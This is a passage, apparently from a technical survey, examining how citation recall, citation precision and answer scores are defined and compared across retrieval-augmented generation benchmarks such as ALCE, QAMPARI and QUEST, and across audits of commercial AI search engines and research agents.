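Another approach is to give partly supported sentences partial credit. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give 1 point for full support, half a point for partial support, and nothing for no support or no citation. An answer with one partly supported, one fully supported and one uncited sentence scores (0.5 + 1 + 0)/3, or 50%, compared with 33% under ALCE's rule. The 2025 track and *MAVIS* (2025), a benchmark for questions about images, use the same weights.

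Whether partial support earns half credit or none makes a large difference because partial support is common. In 2024, human judges without help from a model rated 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its cited passage. They found full support in 2,752, partial support in 1,652 and no support in 2,338. The average on those pairs is 41% with no credit for partial support and 53% with half credit. GPT-4o rated the same pairs and chose partial support much more often, which gives averages of 46% and 64%. Half credit roughly doubles the gap between the human and GPT-4o averages, from about 5 points to 11.

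Giving half credit for partly supported sentences also assigns the same 50% score to two different kinds of answer. One has full support for half its sentences and none for the rest, so a reader could keep the supported half. The other has partial support for every sentence, so each contains an unsupported claim. All-or-nothing scoring separates these answers, at 50% and 0%, but treats a sentence with one unsupported detail the same as one with no support at all. Reporting the shares of sentences with full, partial and no support would avoid both problems.

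TREC scores also differ from ALCE scores because, to save money, the TREC judges looked only at the first passage each sentence cited, although systems could cite up to 20. The first sentence in the French example, which needs both of its passages, would get only half a point at TREC. *MAVIS* instead judges all the cited documents together, as ALCE does.

### How long the cited text is

A longer passage can contain more of the information a statement needs, while a single sentence may depend on the sentences around it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of passage length in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* by dividing documents into chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. They tested four models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on 585 questions and other tasks about long documents. The models always received the whole document, so only the size of the citable chunks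 changed.

Larger chunks normally mean more cited text, which could explain any improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore compared only statements that cited similar amounts of text, for example 8 to 15 sentences in total. Their main comparisons cover 47,297 statements. A language model scored citation recall as 0, 0.5 or 1, based on all the cited chunks together. It scored citation precision as the share of cited chunks with relevant information. Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is low if either is low.

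The best chunk size was larger than the smallest available one in all 16 combinations of model and amount of cited text. It was 4 or 8 sentences in twelve of them, and 16 or 32 in the other four. Compared with the smallest chunks, the best size raised citation F1 by between 2% and 97%, with a median of 40%. These are the results for Llama-70B:

| Sentences cited per statement | F1 with smallest chunks | F1 with best chunks | Relative gain |
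|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 0.506 (1 sentence) | 0.588 (2 sentences) | 16% |
| 4–7 | 0.507 (1 sentence) | 0.687 (4 sentences) | 36% |
| 8–15 | 0.372 (1 sentence) | 0.667 (8 sentences) | 79% |
| 16–31 | 0.398 (2 sentences) | 0.677 (4 sentences) | 70% |
| 32–63 | 0.495 (4 sentences) | 0.688 (32 sentences) | 39% |

Over all statements, switching from single sentences to the chunk size with the best citations changed answer correctness only slightly, by −2.3% to +4.4% depending on the model. Chunk size can also change how the models rank. Among statements citing 16 to 31 sentences, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat both Llama-70B and the 120-billion-parameter model with two-sentence chunks (0.536 against 0.398 and 0.393), but lost to both with four-sentence chunks.

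Wang and colleagues conclude that a single sentence often lacks the context needed to support a claim. In one of their examples, one sentence names Alberic III and another states his relationship to someone else. The model's answer is right, but it cites the sentence with the name, which does not support the claim.

But part of the gain in F1 comes from the definition of precision. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, three of which are relevant and together fully support its statement. Cited as eight one-sentence chunks, they have a precision of 3/8 and an F1 of 0.55. Cited as one eight-sentence chunk, they have a precision of 1 and an F1 of 1. F1 rises by 83% even though the cited text is identical. This example is close to what happened in the study. With one-sentence chunks and 8 to 15 cited sentences, models cited about nine sentences, of which 30% to 39% were relevant.

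Wang and colleagues reply that citation recall does not have this bias, because it depends only on the combined text. Recall peaked below the largest available chunk size in 15 of the 16 combinations, and fell at the last increase in size in 14. These results are good evidence that very large chunks hurt, but they do not show how much of the improvement from small to medium chunks is real. The change in recall is a better guide to that than the change in F1.

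The best chunk size also depends on the task. For Llama-70B, with 16 to 31 sentences cited, summaries of government reports did best with chunks of 16 sentences, while questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles did best with chunks of 4. Choosing one size for each dataset using half the questions and applying it to the other half raised F1 by an average of 23% over single-sentence chunks. ALCE's 100-word passages are probably around five sentences long, so they fall near the middle of the range. The study's criticism applies more to benchmarks that require models to cite single sentences.

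The usual argument for short citations is that people can check them faster. Wang and colleagues did not measure checking speed, but they rated 200 statements themselves and had the impression that very short and very long citations were both awkward. With chunks of one or two sentences, they often had to read beyond the citation to judge the claim. With chunks of 16 or more sentences, they spent most of their effort finding the relevant part.

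## Citation precision: whether each citation supports its statement

Citation precision is the share of citations that count as supporting their statement. Its denominator is the number of citations, so uncited statements don't affect it. A statement can pass the recall test with one good citation and two useless ones, because the evaluator joins the cited passages before checking them. A reader who opens all three would waste time on two of them.

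Gao and colleagues prioritize citation recall over precision, which they value mainly because it saves readers from checking unnecessary passages. Liu and colleagues point out that a response citing every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall but low precision.

### Three rules for counting a citation

A statement may combine information from several sources. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with a separate source for each benefit. The reader needs both sources, and the three rules below all accept both citations. The simplest rule, which would count a citation only if its passage supports the whole statement alone, would reject both and so penalise the system for combining sources.

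ALCE's automatic rule uses the entailment model to look for irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if its passage does not support the statement alone and the statement's other citations, joined together, still support it. In the notation used for citation recall, citation *c* of statement *s* scores:

$$p_{i,j} = 1 \text{ if } r_i = 1 \text{ and } \big[\phi(c_{i,j}, s_i) = 1 \ \text{ or } \ \phi(\mathrm{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c_{i,j}\}), s_i) = 0\big], \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

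Citation precision is averaged over all citations in the response. The rule requires *r* = 1, meaning the citations together support the statement. Without this condition, an unrelated passage attached to an unsupported statement would pass, because the other citations would not support the statement on their own.

If every statement has exactly one citation, precision under this rule always equals recall. Removing the only citation leaves nothing to support the statement, so the citation scores 1 whenever the statement does. For example, Gao and colleagues tested closed-book answers with one post-hoc citation per statement, and precision and recall were both 26.7 on ASQA and both 10.0 on QAMPARI.

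Liu and colleagues have human annotators decide whether each citation gives full, partial or no support. A citation with full support always counts. One with partial support counts only if the statement's citations together support it fully and none of them does so alone. If *T*<sub>fs</sub> is the number of citations that count for full support, *T*<sub>ps</sub> the number that count for partial support, and *N* the number of citations in the response, then:

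$$\text{citation precision} = \frac{T_{fs} + T_{ps}}{N}$$

When Gao and colleagues used human raters to check ALCE, they collected the same three labels but applied a more lenient rule. A citation counts as precise if it fully or partially supports the statement and the statement's citations together fully support it, even if another citation would have been enough alone.

These rules can give very different scores when sources overlap. Suppose, for example, that an answer includes the earlier sentence about France, "Charles X, who came to the throne in 1824, lost it in the July Revolution of 1830." Passages A and D each give the year he became king, B describes his overthrow, and E and F each cover both facts.

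| Passages cited | ALCE, automatic | Liu and colleagues | ALCE, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| A, B and D | 1/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| E and A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| E and F | 2/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 |
| A and D | 0/2 | 0/2 | 0/2 |

When a sentence cites A, B and D, the automatic rule marks A as irrelevant because B and D are enough without it, and D as irrelevant because A and B are enough, so only B counts. Yet deleting both A and D would leave the year 1824 without a source. The rule makes this mistake because it tests the removal of one citation at a time. If D is added to a good pair of citations, D gets no credit and A loses its credit, although all three passages support part of the sentence.

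When a sentence cites E and A, the automatic rule and the rule of Liu and colleagues both reject A because E alone supports the whole sentence. The rule for human raters accepts A because it supports half the sentence.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic rule can wrongly penalise citations that partially support a statement. They tried using ChatGPT to identify these cases, but it performed poorly. Human raters accepted about a third of the citations that the automatic rule flagged as irrelevant, and some of that disagreement must come from the difference between the two rules, not from errors by the entailment model.

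*MAVIS* also gives half credit for partial support in precision. It scores each citation separately, then averages the scores within each sentence and across sentences. This avoids the problem with A, B and D, but a sentence that cites A and B gets only 1/2, even though it needs both citations. A sentence can't score more than 1/2 unless one of its sources fully supports it alone, which discourages combining sources. The rule also gives 1/2 to a sentence that cites only A, while the other three rules give it 0.

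### Redundant citations

ALCE does not require a minimal set of citations. Gao and colleagues note that human writers often cite redundant sources to add credibility, and that readers may want several sources for critical claims such as medical advice. The automatic rule only partly follows this policy, because it accepts a redundant citation that supports the whole sentence, as with E and F, but may penalise one that supports only half of it.

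Spare citations are also useful when a link fails. In *DeepTRACE*, an audit of commercial systems, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) could not read about 15% of the pages the systems listed because they were paywalled or missing. A reader who can't open E can still check the sentence about Charles X with F. Passage A would be a poor substitute because it covers only the accession.

This is a good reason to treat full and partial duplicates differently, as Liu and colleagues do. But their rule gives both a redundant partial source and an irrelevant page a score of 0. The irrelevant page is surely worse, since it may leave readers wondering whether they have missed something. Reporting the two separately would show developers whether to make the system cite less or cite more accurately.

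*DeepTRACE* has two measures that treat redundant sources differently. Citation thoroughness is the number of accurate citations divided by the number of pairs in which a listed source supports a statement. Source necessity is the share of listed sources needed to support all the statements that have support. If a system lists two sources, E and F, that each support its only statement, but cites only E, it scores 1/2 on both measures. Citing F as well would raise thoroughness to 1 but leave necessity at 1/2, since one source is enough to support the statement.

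### Citation F1

Precision and recall each reward a different kind of evasion. A system can protect its precision by citing only its safest statement, or its recall by attaching every plausible page to every sentence. Liu and colleagues combine the two scores in citation F1, their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{citation precision} \cdot \text{citation recall}}{\text{citation precision} + \text{citation recall}}$$

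A system with 90% recall and 10% precision has an ordinary average of 50% but an F1 of 18%. F1 weights recall and precision equally, so it does not reflect the view that recall matters more.

Citation F1 also depends on the precision rule. The sentence that cites A, B and D has a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1/2 under ALCE's automatic rule and 1 under the other two rules. Two papers can therefore report different citation F1 scores for the same text even when their judgments about what each passage contains are the same.

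### The 2023 audit of search engines

Liu and colleagues tested four commercial search engines that write cited answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They collected the responses in February and March 2023, and 34 annotators judged them. The 1,450 queries were of 12 types: seven from Natural Questions, two from the ELI5 forum, and one each from Oxford's All Souls College entrance exam, generated debate topics and how-to articles. Annotators also rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed (its perceived utility) from 1 to 5. The F1 column below is calculated from each engine's average recall and precision.

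| Engine (2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | F1 | Perceived utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 70.9 | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 69.7 | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 | 70.6 | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 18.9 | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | | 4.50 |

On average, about half of the statements had full support, and about a quarter of the citations did not support their statements. YouChat lowers the average recall a great deal, as the other three engines average 65.0. Bing Chat, NeevaAI and perplexity.ai have almost the same F1, although Bing Chat cited much more accurately and left more statements unsupported than the other two.

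The type of query affected recall more than precision:

| Queries | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, with a short answer | 63.4 | 77.4 |
| Natural Questions, with only a long answer | 53.6 | 74.8 |
| Natural Questions, with neither | 53.4 | 73.5 |
| All Souls essay questions | 44.3 | 67.8 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that recall depends on whether the search finds relevant pages. If no page answers the question directly, the engine writes statements that its citations do not support. This fits the ten-point gap in recall between queries with and without a short answer. Precision differs by only three to four points between these queries, perhaps because an engine that finds little to cite often leaves statements uncited, which lowers recall but not precision.

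Across the four engines in the audit, citation precision and perceived utility had a correlation of −0.96. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest utility rating, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest rating. Liu and colleagues think the reason is copying, which also gave ALCE's fake systems near-perfect citation scores. Of the four engines, Bing Chat's wording was the closest to its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution from them.

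This correlation is weak evidence because it rests on four pairs of averages. If precision and utility were unrelated, four systems would still show a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The ratings also differ by only 0.28 points on a five-point scale. A correlation between engines also does not show that the more helpful answers from a single engine have worse citations, which would require comparing individual responses. The copying explanation is plausible for Bing Chat, but perplexity.ai copied the least and still came second on precision.

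### Audits of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to several public systems. Of these, 168 were on debate topics, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology had contributed the other 135. A language model judged whether each listed page supported each statement, about 80,000 judgments in all. Citation accuracy, their name for precision, is the share of citations whose page supports the statement. You.com, Bing's chatbot and Perplexity scored between 40% and 68%. The audit also covered deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, and GPT-5 with ordinary web search:

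| System (August 2025) | Citations per statement | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 1.4 | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| YouChat Deep Research | 0.8 | 72.3 | 83.5 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 0.3 | 62.1 | 13.2 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.2 | 58.0 | 9.1 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.2 | 50.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 0.4 | 31.4 | 17.9 |

The two systems that cited most often also cited most accurately, so a system can cite more without giving up precision. GPT-5 scored 48 points higher in its deep-research mode than with ordinary search, which suggests how a product searches and writes matters at least as much as the underlying model.

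Most of these scores are below the 2023 average of 74.5%, but that does not show that citations got worse. The judge gave only a yes or no, so it could reject both citations for a statement that combines two sources, while the 2023 rule would accept them. The questions also differed, and debate topics already had below-average precision in 2023.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The paper's text gives Gemini 40.3% instead of 50.3%. For Perplexity Deep Research, 97.5% of the statements relevant to the question were not supported by any listed source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. Both figures can be correct only if most of the accurate citations were attached to statements the audit classed as irrelevant.

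Other tests of research agents found higher scores. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports results from DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 set of 100 PhD-level tasks. The share of citations that supported their claim ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

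Three audits from 2026 score each claim or statement instead of each citation, so their results are closer to citation recall than to precision. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of the summaries that Google shows above its search results. They collected them for trending queries in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, did not address 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

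Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, reported a much lower figure for the same product. They entered 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and obtained 12,175 cited statements that they could check. A classifier rated 47.1% of these as supported. Correcting for the classifier's errors raised the estimate to 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting those as failures, as the 2023 audit did, would lower the corrected estimate to about 40%.

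Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their questions were harder and the two studies used different judges. Differences in scoring probably contributed too. Xu and colleagues checked every claim against all the pages cited anywhere in the summary, typically eight, so a claim could pass even if the link next to it led to the wrong page, and a summary could score 100% even if half its citations were useless. They also split sentences into single claims, so one unsupported detail did not make the whole sentence fail.

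*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the citations attached to a claim supported it in only 30% to 46% of cases. For a sizeable share of the remaining claims, the agent's search had returned a supporting page that the agent did not cite.

### Matching a fixed list of references

Another kind of citation precision requires no judgment about support. The dataset's annotators mark the passages that contain the evidence for each question, and the evaluator compares the system's citations with that list. If *C* is the set of passages the system cited and *G* is the reference set:

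$$\text{precision} = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|C|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|C \cap G|}{|G|}$$

Comparing the passages a system cites with a list of correct passages takes little compute and gives the same result every time. Recall also keeps its usual meaning, the share of the correct passages that the system cites. But the comparison cannot show whether a citation supports the sentence it is attached to, so a system that cited the right passages for the wrong sentences would get a perfect score.

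Comparing citations with a reference list also marks a valid citation as wrong if the list omits it, as happened in *Cite Pretrain*. *One Fact, Many Places* used 200 questions for its re-scoring from MMDocRAG, a benchmark in which the system picks its citations from 15 candidate quotes, some of them images. For about 28% of these questions, a quote outside the reference list was enough to establish one of the facts needed for the answer.

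Redundant evidence distorts the scores in two ways. Suppose the reference list contains only a table, and a sentence elsewhere in the document gives the same figure. A system that cites both has a precision of 1/2, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, although both citations support the statement. If the list instead contains both the table and the sentence, a system that cites only the table has a precision of 1 but a recall of 1/2. Its F1 is again 0.67, although the table was enough to support the statement.

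The study corrects for both. It counts a citation as correct if the citation is on the list or is a strict copy, meaning it states the same value for the same thing. It also gives credit for an uncited reference quote if the system's other citations cover all the facts in it. These corrections raised the average F1 of the 91 sets of system outputs from 0.533 to 0.601.

The correction also changed the order of the systems. Among the 65 with an original F1 of at least 0.5, it reversed 11.4% of pairwise comparisons, or about 240 of 2,080. Resampling the questions gave a range of 8.5% to 14.8%. Many reversals were between systems with nearly equal scores, but in 59% of reversals the original scores differed by at least 0.01. GPT-4.1 stayed first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th and a specially trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 20th to 4th.

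Most of this change came from recall. Accepting valid extra citations as correct, without changing recall, left the ranking almost the same. The original scoring had favoured systems that cited every copy of a fact. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini, which also fell, cited about five quotes per question, compared with 1.5 to 2 for the trained Qwen models. So a fixed list can reward redundant citations that ALCE's automatic rule sometimes penalises.

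The exact size of the effect is uncertain because Claude, a language model, made all the annotations. Two human reviewers checked 60 questions across the study's two benchmarks. They confirmed copies in 13 of the 15 MMDocRAG questions that Claude had marked as having them, and found copies in 2 of the 15 it had marked as having none.

Benchmark designers could avoid the problem by listing every passage that establishes each fact, but this takes much more work than marking one. The study tried two easier methods. Matching key words and numbers was unreliable, since only 21% of the links it made between a quote and a fact were correct. Two small open models did better, but of the 49 cases in which an image restated a text or vice versa, one model missed 24 and the other missed 13.

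## Questions with many correct answers

An answer to a list question can name some of the correct items, miss others and add wrong ones. Measuring correctness therefore takes two scores, the share of the correct items that the answer includes and the share of the answer's items that are correct. Citation is also harder, because the items often come from many articles and each needs its own source.

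### Where the reference lists come from

ALCE takes its list questions from QAMPARI. Its sample of 1,000 must be the whole development set, which is exactly that size. Amouyal and colleagues built most of QAMPARI's questions from 135 relations in Wikidata, such as receiving an award or writing a screenplay. Combining these relations with entities produced 1.4 million queries with at least five answers each.

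They then searched Wikipedia for a sentence stating each answer. But a page may mention a name for other reasons. The article on *The Goonies*, for example, mentions Steven Spielberg several times, mostly not as a screenwriter. So they turned each fact into a plain sentence, such as "The Goonies has Steven Spielberg as screenwriter", and used an entailment model to check whether the candidate evidence implied it. According to a manual analysis, this step removed 70% of the false matches and 7.5% of the correct ones.

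A query was kept if at least 80% of its answers passed, which left about 61,000 simple queries. Each reference list contains only the answers that passed. Crowd workers later confirmed 96.6% of the answers to the development and test questions. About half of these questions have eight or more answers, and 3.5% have more than 50.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose a system lists *n* items, *p* of them match a reference answer, and together they cover *r* of the answers in the reference list *Y*. ALCE's scores are then:

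$$\text{answer precision} = \frac{p}{n}, \qquad \text{answer recall} = \frac{r}{|Y|}, \qquad \text{recall-5} = \frac{\min(5,\ r)}{\min(5,\ |Y|)}$$

Recall-5 gives full marks for five correct answers, however long the reference list is. Gao and colleagues introduced it because people often want only a few examples. Every QAMPARI question has at least five reference answers, so the denominator is always 5.

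A response can get a perfect recall-5 score while omitting two answers to a question with seven reference answers, the median, or 45 answers to a question with 50. That seems reasonable for someone who wants a film to watch, but not for someone asking "Which drugs are effective against skin cancer?", which Amouyal and colleagues give as an example of why list questions matter.

Their own results from 2022 show how much a combined score can hide. They used keyword search with two kinds of reader. One read up to 200 passages separately and pooled the answers, while the other read 50 passages together and wrote a single list. Both had been trained on QAMPARI and Natural Questions:

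| Reader (2022) | Answer recall | Answer precision | Answer F1 | Questions with at least 80% of answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages read separately | 47.9 | 28.2 | 30.5 | 31.2% |
| Passages read together | 26.9 | 37.7 | 29.7 | 7.4% |

The F1 scores are almost equal, but the reader that pools its answers is much better for someone who needs a nearly complete list and can tolerate more wrong items.

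### Checking the citations of single items

A list item such as "*Mulan*" is not a claim by itself, so the scorer has to combine it with the question before checking its citation. Two published adaptations of ALCE's scoring code, *run_eli5_eval.py* and *evaluator.py* (part of the Citelab toolkit), split the list at its commas and put the question in front of each item. The hypothesis for the entailment model is then "Which films have Gong Li as a member of their cast? Mulan".

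A question followed by a name is an odd hypothesis because it can't be true or false. Amouyal and colleagues avoided the problem by writing a plain sentence for each fact. It is hard to know how much the wording matters, because Gao and colleagues compared their citation scores with human judgments on ASQA and ELI5 but not on QAMPARI.

Splitting at commas also causes errors. A system that correctly lists *Crouching Tiger, Hidden Dragon* is marked as giving two wrong answers, "Crouching Tiger" and "Hidden Dragon". If the citation comes after the full title, the first half also counts as an uncited statement. ALCE also discards everything after the first line break, so a model that puts each item on its own line would be judged only on the first. Gao and colleagues report that the models they tested kept to the required format, but it is worth checking this before testing a newer model.

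In *run_eli5_eval.py*, repeated items count separately towards answer precision. A system that listed one correct film five times would have an answer precision of 100% but a recall-5 of 20%.

### A worked example

Suppose the reference list for the Gong Li question has 13 films, and a system lists six films with one citation each. Five are on the reference list. The sixth, *Hero*, is wrong because Gong Li is not in it. The entailment model finds that four of the six citations support their items, which could happen in either of these ways:

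| Film listed | On the reference list | Supported, case A | Supported, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Farewell My Concubine* | yes | yes | yes |
| *The Story of Qiu Ju* | yes | yes | yes |
| *Mulan* | yes | yes | yes |
| *Saturday Fiction* | yes | yes | no |
| *The Monkey King 2* | yes | no | no |
| *Hero* | no | no | yes |

The scores are the same in both cases:

- Answer recall is 5/13, or 38%.
- Recall-5 is 5/5, or 100%.
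- Answer precision is 5/6, or 83%.
- Citation recall is 4/6, or 67%.

But the system gave four answers that are both correct and supported in case A, and only three in case B. In case B, the entailment model accepts a citation for a film that Gong Li never made, either because the source is wrong or because the model misclassified it. None of ALCE's scores distinguishes the two cases.

### ChatGPT's lists in 2023

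Gao and colleagues report these results for QAMPARI:

| System (2023) | Items listed | Recall-5 | Answer precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 5 passages | 5.0 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.5 |
| ChatGPT, closed-book with post-hoc citations | 17.0 | 32.9 | 19.8 | 10.0 |
| ChatGPT-16K, 5 passages | 4.9 | 21.1 | 22.0 | 20.7 |
| ChatGPT-16K, 20 passages | 7.6 | 26.4 | 21.1 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4, 5 passages | 4.4 | 22.2 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
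| GPT-4, 20 passages | 6.8 | 29.6 | 26.2 | 27.4 |

ChatGPT had a higher recall-5 without passages than with five passages, but its citation recall was only half as high. Much of this contrast comes from the length of its lists. The lists it wrote without passages had more than three times as many items as those it wrote from passages, and their items were about as likely to be right (19.8% against 20.8%).

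The denominator of recall-5 is always 5, so multiplying a score by 5 gives the average number of correct answers per question, counting at most five for each. By this count, closed-book ChatGPT averaged 1.6 correct answers, compared with 1.0 when it had passages. It listed 12 more items for a gain of 0.6 correct answers, although the count excludes any correct answers beyond the fifth on a question.

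List length also affects how citation recall should be interpreted. Multiplying citation recall by the average number of items gives a rough estimate of 1.7 supported items per closed-book list and 1.0 per list written from passages. So the closed-book lists probably contained more supported items, but a reader would have to find them among about 15 unsupported ones.

Gao and colleagues read some of the outputs and concluded that irrelevant passages distracted the models. Distraction may be part of the reason, but if it were the main one, answer precision should have been clearly lower with passages than without. A simpler explanation is that five passages contain only a few of the answers, so a model that relies on them writes a short list. The results with 20 passages fit this explanation, since both models wrote longer lists and had higher recall-5. GPT-4's citation recall rose slightly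 as its lists grew, so longer lists need not have worse citations.

With five passages, ChatGPT's answer precision and citation recall are almost equal, at 20.8 and 20.5, but the correct items were not necessarily the supported ones. When Gao and colleagues gave ChatGPT passages chosen to contain the answers, answer precision rose to 36.9 but citation recall only to 24.1. On average, at least 13% of the items in a list were therefore correct but failed the citation check. Either ChatGPT cited the wrong passages for them or the entailment model rejected good citations.

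### Right answers missing from the reference list

Gong Li also stars in *Shanghai Triad*. If the system had listed that film instead of *Hero* and the reference list had left it out, answer precision would still be 5/6, although every item would be right.

QAMPARI has gaps of this kind. A correct answer is missing from its reference list if Wikidata lacks the fact or the search for evidence failed. Amouyal and colleagues estimated the size of the problem with 200 test questions. One author spent up to 12 minutes on each, looking for further correct answers, and found some for 70% of the questions. The average was 3.1 new answers per question and the maximum was 16. Even these longer lists are incomplete, since finishing them would mean reading all of Wikipedia.

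Adding the new answers to the reference list raised the answer precision of four systems by 5 to 6 points, for example from 34.6 to 40.6. Answer recall rose by about 3 points for the systems that read passages together and fell by about 2 for those that read them separately. Recall can move either way because the new answers lengthen the list, but some items previously marked wrong now count as correct.

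The systems' ranking by F1 did not change, and Amouyal and colleagues conclude that the original lists are safe to use for comparisons. Four systems of two designs are limited evidence for that conclusion. An incomplete list would lower the score of a system that often finds obscure correct answers more than it lowered the scores of these four.

Recall-5 is less vulnerable than ordinary recall to gaps in the reference list. Its denominator stays at 5 when the list grows, so adding a missing answer can raise the score but never lower it. Citation recall does not use the reference list, so *Shanghai Triad* would count as supported if its cited passage named Gong Li in the cast.

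Evaluators could use this difference to find answers missing from the reference list. If an item doesn't match the list but has a supporting passage, it may be one of these, and a person could check it by reading 100 words. ALCE's tests must have included some such items. When ChatGPT worked from summaries of ten passages, 23.6% of its items were supported but only 21.2% matched the reference list, so at least 2.4% were supported but scored as wrong. Some of those were surely mistakes by the entailment model or different spellings of a reference answer.

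Some reference answers in ALCE may also have no supporting passage that a system could find. Amouyal and colleagues took their evidence from Wikipedia as of August 2021, but systems in ALCE search a snapshot from December 2018.

### Answers that need several passages

About 40% of QAMPARI's development and test questions combine two Wikidata facts, so an answer may need two passages. Some ask for items that appear on two lists, such as films that one person produced and another directed. Others require an intermediate step, as in "From which country did Seattle Storm make draft selections?" To support the answer "Australia", a system could cite one passage showing that the team drafted Lauren Jackson and another showing that she is Australian.

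Under ALCE's rule, citing both would pass, while citing only one would normally fail. But the item is just the word "Australia", so the entailment model and the reader have to infer the connection through a player whom neither the question nor the answer names.

One of the 2022 systems did best on overlap questions, with an answer F1 of 40.0 compared with 23.1 on simple Wikidata questions. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that shorter reference lists helped, and that the model could often guess the answer from one of the two passages or from memory. A guess from one passage can be right, but that passage supports only half of what the question asks. Accuracy on these questions may therefore be a poor measure of how well a system combines its sources.

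*QUEST* (Malaviya, Shaw and colleagues, 2023) studied questions with several conditions more systematically. Its 3,357 queries about films, books, plants and animals combine up to three Wikipedia categories by intersection ("1991 novels set in Iceland"), union ("Trees of Manitoba or Subarctic America") or difference ("Indian sport films that are not about cricket"). The queries have 10.5 answers on average. Each answer has a document based on its Wikipedia page, and annotators judged from that document alone whether the answer met all the conditions.

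For films and books, the annotators also marked the sentences that showed this. About 69% of the answers had complete evidence in their document. Another 30% had only partial evidence, because at least one condition required background knowledge or reasoning. If a system returned the exact reference lists and cited each answer's own document, its citation recall under ALCE's all-or-nothing rule would be about 69%, assuming the judge agreed with the annotators. A low score on such questions can therefore result from incomplete evidence in the documents as well as from poor citing.

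Conditions with "not" are especially hard to support. An article about a hockey film is unlikely to mention that the film is not about cricket, though readers can infer this from the plot summary. For "Orchids of Indonesia and Malaysia but not Thailand", an article that names Indonesia and Malaysia is sufficient evidence only if it gives the plant's full range.

Gaps in the underlying data also affect these queries differently, because they can add wrong answers to the reference list as well as remove right ones. Wikipedia editors sometimes leave an article out of a category it belongs to. A list of Indian sport films that are not about cricket will omit a qualifying film if it is missing from the Indian sport films category, and will wrongly include an Indian cricket film if it is missing only from the cricket category.

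The annotators could remove wrong answers of this kind, and they rejected about 24% of the query-document pairs they judged. They did not judge pairs about plants or animals, which required too much specialist knowledge. Even for films, three annotators agreed on whether a document was relevant in only 61% of 905 trial cases.

Invented data avoid such gaps. *Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (2026) introduces LIMIT+, which has 700 queries about 50,000 artificial entities, each described by an explicit list of attributes, so a program can compute the exact answers to every query. But such lists are much easier to interpret than encyclopedia articles, where the evidence may be partial or implied.

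### How many of the answers a search can find

Search has improved since ALCE, but it still misses many answers. *RVR* (Qian, Chen and Choi, 2026) searches twice to try to find more of them. A language model picks out the relevant passages from the first search, and the system adds some of them to the query. It then searches again, using a retriever trained to find relevant passages that are not yet in the query.

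The table gives the results for the best of the three retrievers. An answer counts as covered if its name appears in any of the 100 retrieved passages, and a question counts as fully covered if all its answers are covered.

| Search method (2026) | QAMPARI, answers covered | QAMPARI, questions fully covered | QUEST, answers covered | QUEST, questions fully covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, retriever as released | 62.3% | 26.1% | 26.6% | 4.8% |
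| One search, retriever trained on QAMPARI | 66.0% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 4.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch agent | 57.0% | 20.4% | 22.0% | 3.3% |
| SearchR1 agent | 57.7% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 3.5% |
| *RVR*, two searches | 68.7% | 33.7% | 30.5% | 6.0% |

The best method found all the answers for only a third of QAMPARI questions and 6% of QUEST questions. On average, the first search found 7.5 answers per question and the second added 0.7. QUEST's scores are much lower, probably because a retriever has to match several conditions at once. The retrievers also had no training on QUEST.

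The two agents, which write their own search queries, covered fewer answers than a single ordinary search. Qian and colleagues suggest this is because training rewarded the agents for answering questions that take several steps, not for finding every answer. The agents used open models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial agents might do better. Tongyi DeepResearch took about 345 seconds per question, compared with 8.5 for *RVR*.

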